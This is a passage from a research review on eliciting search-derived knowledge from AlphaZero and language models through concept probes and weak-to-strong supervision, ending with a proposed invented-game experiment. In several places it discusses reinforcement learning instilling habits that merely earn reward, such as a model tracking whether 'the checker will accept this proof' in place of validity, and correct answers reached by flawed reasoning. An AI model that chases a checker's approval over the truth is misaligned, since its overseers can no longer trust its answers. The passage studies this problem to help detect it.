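Only neuron 1 is clearly higher in the preferred line both times, so the sparsest solution puts all its weight there. AlphaZero's last shared layer has 16,384 neurons, and a vector can easily fit one position by accident, so the researchers need other positions where the same vector separates good lines from bad ones. They call these positions prototypes and use them to test a concept and to teach it.

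#### The two filters

The first filter tests whether a concept is teachable. Schut and colleagues used the latest AlphaZero checkpoint that agreed with the final network on less than 20% of a concept's prototypes as the student. They trained it to match the final network's policy on some of the prototypes and tested it on others. As a control, they trained another copy of the checkpoint on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

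For the concepts the paper illustrates, training on prototypes helped the student much more than training on random positions. After 50 passes over a small set of prototypes, the student did as well on new prototypes as a network trained by self-play for 10,000 to 250,000 steps. Using this teaching test to filter candidate concepts removed 97.6% of them.

The second filter tests for novelty. The researchers recorded the network's activations on positions from AlphaZero's games and on positions from grandmasters' games, and extracted the main directions in each set. If $u_i^{H}$ are the directions from human games and $u_i^{A}$ the ones from AlphaZero's, the score for a concept is

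$$\min_\beta \Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_i u_i^{H} \Big\rVert^2 - \min_\gamma \Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \gamma_i u_i^{A} \Big\rVert^2$$

A positive score means AlphaZero's games describe the concept better. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every number of directions $k$ they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

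The novelty filter compares positions from human games with positions from AlphaZero's games, both as AlphaZero's network represents them. An idea that grandmasters understand but rarely get to use could therefore count as novel. In the last shared layer, the positions from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions and those from human games spanned 7,857. This suggests that AlphaZero's games contain something extra, but not that all of it is useful.

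### Teaching four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then taught the surviving concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each worked on a different set of three or four concepts. They first solved four puzzles per concept, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and finally solved new ones. The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the rounds before and after the teaching. They never named the concepts or told the grandmasters which puzzles shared a concept.

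| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, provoking a pawn move that weakened Black's king, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. Several moves later, the weakness let White give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, a sacrifice that would otherwise lose. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles before the teaching and two of four afterwards.

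All four improved, but the evidence is weak. Results got better for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. If teaching had no effect and each change was equally likely to be an improvement or a decline, at least eight of the ten changes would be improvements about 5% of the time.

The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but that standard error looks too small. The gains total 11 puzzles, and even the most uniform set of changes that fits the published counts gives a standard error of about 0.32. The average would then be at most 2.7 standard errors above zero instead of seven, and this calculation treats results from the same person as independent.

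The larger problem is that every player received the teaching. A control group could have studied AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions, as the control student did in the teachability test. Without one, we can't tell whether the players learned the concepts or just learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility but consider it less likely with players who routinely look for unobvious ideas. They describe the study as a proof of concept.

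The study also counts an answer as correct when it matches AlphaZero's, so it measures agreement with the network rather than strength in games. The grandmasters' comments suggest that they understood at least some of the plans, but the researchers had trouble describing the concepts in words and admit that it isn't obvious what the two positions they discuss in detail have in common.

### What a supervisor can do without the tree

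A probe can only find what its labels describe. A supervisor who doesn't play chess well could still use a program to label mobility or bishop pairs, and could take the solutions to tactical puzzles from a database. But nobody can label positions for an idea that no one has had yet. Schut and colleagues avoided this problem by using search to determine which lines were better, so no person had to judge them.

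*Unsupervised methods for concept discovery in AlphaZero*, a post on LessWrong, connects its method to eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it represents when its supervisor can't check the answer. The post also cites Collin Burns's argument that methods that need no human labels should scale to superhuman systems. But the method still depends on the search to judge positions reliably. If the search misjudges a position, as KataGo's did with ring-shaped groups, the vector will separate what the search rates highly from what it rates poorly, and the mistake will look like a concept.

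In chess, losing the original search tree hardly matters, because anyone with the network and the rules can generate another. Someone training a look-ahead probe could even skip the search, let the network play both sides, and use its later moves as labels. This would test whether the network represents its later moves in advance, but not whether those moves are good.

A reinforcement-learning run on a language model produces no search tree, but a developer with a verifier could sample new answers and compare the accepted ones with the rejected ones. This should get harder as training succeeds, because a model that nearly always gets a problem right produces few wrong answers to compare, though earlier checkpoints could provide more. Schut and colleagues also used old checkpoints, both to find positions where two versions chose different moves and to test teachability, so a developer who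 wants to study what a run added has good reason to keep earlier checkpoints.

With only the final weights and no verifier, the supervisor can still split the activations into patterns, as McGrath and colleagues did. But the supervisor can't tell from the patterns alone which are mistakes, which are familiar ideas in an unfamiliar form, and which are discoveries.

Schut and colleagues attribute the 97.6% rejection rate to the choice of student, so many candidate concepts may have failed because earlier versions of AlphaZero already found the moves. Others probably fitted a single position by accident, and some may have described something real and useful that a student can't learn from a small set of examples. The filter discards all of these together, and the grandmasters saw only concepts that another network had already learned easily. The results therefore don't show how much of AlphaZero's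 knowledge people could acquire.

Amplifying or removing the rejected vectors could help separate these cases. The 2023 preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* describes a similar test, which amplifies a concept vector inside the network to see how it affects play. If removing a rejected vector made the network weaker across many new positions, the vector would be a good candidate for knowledge that the network uses but that this method can't teach.

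## Drawing out search-derived knowledge with weak supervision

A supervisor who can't find a concept in a model's activations can still try to train the model to answer questions about it. But the supervisor has to supply the training labels and will get some wrong. A model that learns to copy the labels will do no better than the supervisor. The supervisor hopes the labels will instead show the model which question to answer, and that it will then answer from its own, better knowledge.

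### The weak-to-strong experiment

Burns and colleagues studied this problem by putting a small language model in the place of the human supervisor. For each task, they trained three models:

1. Weak supervisor. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, mistakes included.
2. Strong student. They fine-tuned a larger model on the small model's labels.
3. Strong ceiling. They fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on correct labels to estimate how well it could do the task.

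The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the student's position between the other two. EleutherAI's *weak to strong* gives the formula:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 78% and the ceiling 90%, the PGR is 18/30, or 0.6. A student that copies its supervisor exactly, including its mistakes, has a PGR of 0.

PGR is unreliable when the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is small. If the supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling is 62%, a one-point chance variation in the strong model's score changes PGR by 0.5. The ceiling is also only an estimate of what the strong model knew beforehand, because training on correct labels can teach it something new.

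### Results by task

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. The three groups of tasks gave very different results:

| Task | PGR with plain fine-tuning | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets, as yes-or-no questions | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding confident answers: nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and largest student |
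| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 40% when the two models were close in size | Passing labels up through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% | First training on the text of the answers, without the preferences |

The third task is the closest to how developers supervise chatbots, and plain fine-tuning worked worst on it.

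In the chess task, the model read the moves of a game and had to write the best next move. Its pretraining data included many games by players rated 1800 or higher. For a given supervisor, PGR fell as the student got larger. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, fine-tuning sometimes made the student worse.

PGR can hide this kind of damage because it leaves out the strong model's performance before fine-tuning. Suppose the supervisor solves 20% of puzzles, the strong model solves 40% without fine-tuning, and the ceiling is 60%. If training on weak labels lowers the strong model to 35%, the PGR is still 0.375. Anyone using weak supervision to draw out knowledge should therefore also test the strong model before training.

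A supervisor might instead label only the easy cases, where the labels can be trusted. Burns and colleagues tried this by fine-tuning models on easy chess puzzles with correct solutions. The models improved on somewhat harder puzzles, but on the hardest ones they did about as well as without fine-tuning, or slightly worse. The result is discouraging for anyone whose verifier works only on small problems.

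### Letting the student disagree

The method that worked best on the language datasets rewards the student for trusting its own judgment. For a yes-or-no question, the student's training target becomes

$$(1-\alpha)\, f_w(x) + \alpha\, \hat f(x)$$

where $f_w(x)$ is the supervisor's probability of "yes" and $\hat f(x)$ is the student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1. The number $\alpha$ starts at zero and rises to 0.75 for the largest students. If the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student leans towards "yes", the target ends up at 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. The student can then overrule the label.

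This raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. It also made students copy fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. Even without it, larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones.

The method depends on the student's initial answers usually being right. That is a reasonable assumption for questions about everyday facts, but a model trained by reinforcement learning may be just as confident in an answer that was rewarded for the wrong reason, and the method would strengthen that confidence too. Burns and colleagues also warn that future models may be very good at predicting what people would say, which would make a human supervisor's mistakes easier to copy than a small model's.

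Fine-tuning a strong model on weak labels can make its knowledge easier to read, even when the model still repeats some of the labels' mistakes. Researchers fine-tuned a strong model this way, then fitted a linear probe with correct labels. The probe reached 78% accuracy, up from 72% without the fine-tuning.

### How much depends on human text

Some of the results are consistent with pretraining leakage, the possibility that the strong model had already seen similar questions with good answers. On many of the language tasks, prompting the largest models with five correctly solved examples worked about as well as fine-tuning them, so the knowledge was evidently easy to elicit.

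The experiment with the image classifier AlexNet avoids the problem, because its students had never seen labels. AlexNet itself classified 56.6% of test images correctly. The researchers trained a linear classifier on each student's frozen activations, using AlexNet's labels:

| Student | With AlexNet's labels | With correct labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| ViT-B/8 | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

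No text or label had ever described the search-derived knowledge to the student, but weak supervision drew it out about as well as it drew out knowledge in many of the language tasks. The stronger student gave better answers but recovered a smaller share of its performance gap.

But AlexNet had learned the categories from human labels, whereas a supervisor may have no category that matches what a search found.

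### What the theory requires

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* makes precise the idea that weak labels select something the student already has. Awano and Suzuki represent each input as a list of $d$ numbers and let the true reward be a sum over tasks:

$$r^*(x) = \sum_k r_k(\theta_k^\top x)$$

Each task depends on the input through a single direction $\theta_k$. Pretraining has narrowed that direction down to a space of $s$ dimensions, far fewer than $d$, but does not determine it. The supervisor is a small network trained on one of the tasks.

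They prove that the student can find the direction from roughly $s^{3/2}$ of the supervisor's labels. The supervisor needed about $d^{p/2}s^{(p-2)/2}$ examples to learn the same task, where $p$ measures how well hidden the signal is. With $d = 10{,}000$, $s = 100$ and $p = 4$, that is about 1,000 examples for the student and ten billion for the supervisor, ignoring constants and logarithms. The student needs fewer because it only has to search a small space.

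The theorem makes two demanding assumptions. Nearly all the training inputs must come from the right small space, and the supervisor's direction must already be almost correct, with an error of at most about $1/\sqrt{s}$, or 0.1 in this example. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing for a supervisor that has not learned the concept. When the assumptions hold, the student gains the skill efficiently and keeps its others, but the theorem does not guarantee that its error on the new skill will be lower than the supervisor's.

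The earlier paper *A statistical framework for weak-to-strong generalization* also proves that weak feedback can draw out a pretrained model's latent knowledge, by treating the problem as transfer learning. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) study why pretraining matters in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. In their simplified model, the student must find one target direction, and pretraining starts it along the most prominent direction in the data.

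Without pretraining, the student starts in a random direction, which in 10,000 dimensions is typically about 89.4° from the target. If the concept is hard and the number of examples only grows in proportion to $d$, the student makes essentially no progress, even with correct labels. If pretraining starts the student close enough to the target, training moves it closer until the supervisor's bias prevents further progress. The proof guarantees this only for starting angles below a limit, which ranges from 0.6° to 6.1° depending on the network's activation function, but in simulations it worked from starting angles as large as about 50°.

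Yao and colleagues then tested 154 checkpoints from the pretraining of Pythia-6.9B and 317 from OLMo-7B. They trained each checkpoint on a smaller model's judgments of which answers were more helpful or less harmful. The earliest checkpoints did not outperform the smaller model. Results improved as pretraining went on and then levelled off.

A linear probe's accuracy on a checkpoint predicted how well that checkpoint would learn from weak labels, with an $R^2$ of about 0.90 in the best case. This is less surprising given that the students were also linear classifiers on a frozen network, so the two measurements differed mainly in the source of their labels.

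Neither proof depends on where the student's knowledge came from. If reinforcement learning makes a feature prominent enough, weak labels could select it just as they select a feature learned from text. But the labels must also tend toward the correct answer, which is harder when the supervisor doesn't understand the discovery.

### Whether search makes knowledge easier or harder to reach

There is a good argument that search-derived knowledge should be easy to draw out. Training compiled it into the weights because it changed which answers the model gave, so the network has to compute it in some form whenever it matters. A fact that appeared once in pretraining text doesn't have this role in producing answers. The chess evidence partly supports this argument. Jenner and colleagues used probes to read a future move from Leela's network, and showed through interventions that the network used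 it.

However, a network can contain useful knowledge that doesn't reach its output. Leela's lost solutions appeared in an intermediate layer but not in its final choice. *Inside-Out*, the 2025 study of hidden factual knowledge by Gekhman and others, found answers that a language model could score correctly but almost never wrote.

The argument also proves less than it seems to, because if the knowledge does drive the model's moves, a supervisor can get it by letting the model play. Weak labels are for questions that the model doesn't already answer by acting, such as whether a plan is safe or a step in a proof is sound. AlphaZero's network is trained to estimate the value of positions as well as choose moves. GRPO has no value network, so a language model trained with it may learn to write good solutions without learning to judge unfinished ones. Models that check their own work presumably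 learn some of this judgment anyway.

A supervisor can benefit from a concept without naming it. This weakens one of the pessimists' arguments, that search may leave only preferences between moves, with no matching human concept. Schut and colleagues had to discard 97.6% of their candidate concepts because they could not teach them even to an earlier version of AlphaZero. But a model could use an unnamed concept to answer a question that people understand, such as "Will White win?" The supervisor would get a better verdict without an explanation, so the objection applies more to what weak supervision can reveal than to whether it works.

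Another worry is that the knowledge may be spread over a long chain of thought instead of being contained in any one activation. Duan and colleagues' results support this for difficult exam questions, where training a model to answer immediately recovered at most a quarter of the gain from reasoning. The language tasks in the weak-to-strong experiments required only a yes or no from a single forward pass, so they don't show how well weak labels work when the student has to write thousands of tokens first.

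The most serious objection is that reinforcement learning teaches a model both knowledge and habits that merely earned reward. Suppose a model has one feature for "this proof is valid" and another for "the checker will accept this proof". The two nearly always agree on problems that a weak supervisor can handle, so the supervisor's labels don't determine which feature the student learns to use. But the two features differ on hard problems, where the supervisor most needs help.

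### Passing on what a weak model learned

Some recent experiments use a weak teacher with models that write long solutions, and the teacher provides more than flawed labels. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran reinforcement learning on a small model, where it takes less compute, and then passed the result to a stronger one. Their method transfers only the change that reinforcement learning made to the small model, whereas ordinary on-policy distillation would make the student imitate the small model, including its weaknesses.

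Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the small model before reinforcement learning, $\pi_T$ the same model afterwards, and $\pi_S$ the strong student. Ideally, training produces

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_S(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_T(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ controls how closely the student stays to its original policy. With $\alpha = 1$ and two possible ways to begin a solution, this might give:

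| | Opening A | Opening B |
|---|---|---|
| Small model before reinforcement learning | 20% | 80% |
| Small model afterwards | 40% | 60% |
| Strong student at the start | 50% | 50% |
| Student after imitating the small model | 40% | 60% |
| Student after applying the change | 73% | 27% |

Reinforcement learning taught the small model to use opening A more often. But imitating the small model would make the student use opening A less, because the student already prefers it more strongly than the small model does.

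The same thing happened in practice. Reinforcement learning raised the small model's score on AIME 2024 from 28.5% to 51.3%. The student, DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model, started at 56.7%. Training it to imitate the small model lowered its score to about 50%, while applying the change that reinforcement learning had made to the small model raised it to 63.1%. Qwen3-4B, which started even further ahead of the small model, rose from 72.5% to 77.6%.

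This comes close to the case in question, because the 7-billion-parameter student had learned from solutions by a model trained with reinforcement learning. But the gain could also have come from other things the student knew or from something it learned during the transfer, and Feng and colleagues had no matched student without the earlier discoveries for comparison. Their small model had also trained on problems whose answers were checked by a verifier, so its advice was much better informed than advice from a person who can't check the answers.

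Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, give the weak teacher a smaller part. The student practises with a verifier, which determines the update $g$ to its output scores at each token. If $d$ is the direction in which reinforcement learning changed the teacher, the student trains on

$$\tilde g = g + \lambda\,(d^\top g)\,d$$

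With $g = (3, 4)$, $d = (1, 0)$ and $\lambda = 1$, the update becomes $(6, 4)$. When the verifier's update is zero, the teacher adds nothing, so it can speed up learning but can't provide a separate training objective.

Students trained this way reached the teacher's level with 33% to 67% fewer updates than GRPO needed. Their answers stayed closer in style to those of models trained with the verifier alone than to the teacher's. The method is a useful way to save computation, but its supervision comes from the verifier, so the result is weak evidence about supervisors who have no verifier.

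### Right answers to the wrong problem

An even odder kind of help comes from mistakes. Deng (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts*, trained Mathstral-7B on mathematics problems with a variant of GRPO. Each prompt also contained a wrong solution that a smaller model had written for a different problem. The drafts gave no useful information about the answer, and Deng left them out at test time. The scores below are percentages:

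| | MATH-500, one attempt | AIME 2025, 1,024 attempts | AIME 2026, 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.2 | 58.4 | 62.7 |
| GRPO without drafts | 70.8 | 66.9 | 61.6 |
| GRPO with mismatched wrong drafts | 72.0 | 72.6 | 71.7 |

Deng argues that the drafts drew out abilities that ordinary reinforcement learning leaves dormant. When the drafts were for the same problem, the model copied correct ones and seemed to become anchored to the mistakes in wrong ones. Irrelevant drafts left it to work out its own solution, and its answers stayed longer and more varied during training. This explanation remains a hypothesis. The method did not help on AIME 2024, where it scored 68.3% at 1,024 attempts, compared with 73.0% for ordinary GRPO.

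The AIME gains are hard to interpret because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Someone guessing at random would get a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts with a probability of

$$1 - 0.999^{1024} \approx 64\%$$

which is about what the untrained model scored. Models don't guess evenly, so this isn't an exact baseline, but success at such a large number of attempts is poor evidence of understanding.

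Deng checked the reasoning behind 239 correct answers, using two language models as judges and a further check to settle their disagreements. The reasoning had a serious flaw in 231 cases (96.7%). One solution reached the right answer despite assuming that $x$ and $x^3$ always leave the same remainder when divided by 27, which is false for $x = 2$.

The 96.7% applies to the 239 correct answers Deng chose, not to the model's correct answers in general. Deng took them from problems that one model solved and another never did in 4,096 attempts, which favours lucky hits on very hard problems. The model trained with drafts produced 174 of the answers, of which only eight were sound or mostly sound. The other 65 came from the models it was compared with, and all were flawed.

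The best example of a new ability is also less impressive on a closer check, because the drafts were evidently not necessary for it. On one AIME 2026 problem, the original model failed every time, and the model trained with drafts succeeded 74 times, five of them with sound reasoning. But GRPO without drafts succeeded 157 times, and six of those solutions were sound or mostly sound.

The scan supports the worry that knowledge gets mixed with rewarded habits. Ding and colleagues found flaws in 20% to 40% of correct solutions on more ordinary problems. Deng's sample suggests that the share can be far higher at the edge of a model's ability, where new discoveries would appear. A supervisor who judges only final answers could easily mistake lucky guesses for knowledge that training has drawn out.

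### A direct test

None of these weak-supervision experiments compares a model that contains search results with an otherwise similar model that lacks them. Such a comparison needs a subject with no human record and an independent way to establish the truth. An invented board game would do:

1. Invent the game. It might be a variant of Hex with an extra rule, small enough that an exact solver can work out who wins from many positions.
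2. Train the search student. Expert iteration produces strong moves from the rules alone, and a pretrained language model trains on them.
3. Train the matched student. The same language model trains on the same positions for equally long, but with moves from a program that doesn't search. Molfetta and colleagues' board-game study shows why this is necessary, since such a control produced most of their best gain in mathematics.
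4. Create the weak supervisor. A small model learns from a few correct labels and then predicts whether the player to move will win.
5. Fine-tune on the labels. One copy of each student trains on the weak labels and another on correct ones.
6. Measure. Compare accuracy, PGR and linear probes on new positions, with a probe on a randomly initialised network as a control.

The question should be who will win, because the search student already shows its preferred moves by playing. The number of labels should also be small, because with enough correct labels the matched student could learn the game from them, and its ceiling would no longer indicate what it knew beforehand.

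Suppose the weak supervisor is right 65% of the time. These invented results show what the two sides would expect:

| | Ceiling | After weak labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched student | 72% | 69% | 0.57 |
| Search student if the knowledge comes out | 90% | 85% | 0.80 |
| Search student if it stays hidden | 90% | 69% | 0.16 |

A result like the second row would support the optimists, since the matched student had the same labels but did much worse. The third row would support the pessimists. PGR alone isn't enough, because a search student that reached 79% would have a PGR of 0.56, about the same as the matched student's, even though it gained 14 points and the matched student gained only 4. The test also needs many positions. With 1,000 positions, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points, which is a fifth of the matched student's entire gap.

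The probes would help explain a failure. If a probe trained on correct labels did nearly as well as the ceiling, the model would hold the knowledge in a simple form that training on weak labels had failed to pick out, and better methods might still reach it. If the probe did poorly but fine-tuning on correct labels reached 90%, the knowledge would be there in a more complex form. If even the ceiling were no higher than the matched student's, the model would apparently have learned from search how to choose moves, but not a judgment that a few labels could bring out.

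A third student would test whether the origin of the knowledge matters. It would learn the same strategies from written explanations, with enough training to reach the same 90% ceiling. If weak labels then brought it to 85% but the search student to only 75%, the PGRs would be 0.8 and 0.4, which would directly support the suspicion that human text makes knowledge unusually easy to draw out. Similar PGRs for the two students would count against it. Repeating the comparison with written reasoning allowed would show whether any difference comes from knowledge that a single forward pass can't express.

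The experiment could also include a deliberate mistake to separate knowledge from rewarded habits. The search would train with a checker that wrongly counts one rare pattern as a win, while the weak supervisor would label only positions where the faulty checker and the real rules agree. The student would then be tested on positions where the checker and the rules disagree. If it followed the real rules, that would be evidence that weak labels can be used to draw out the truth, whereas following the faulty checker would suggest that they draw out whatever earned reward.
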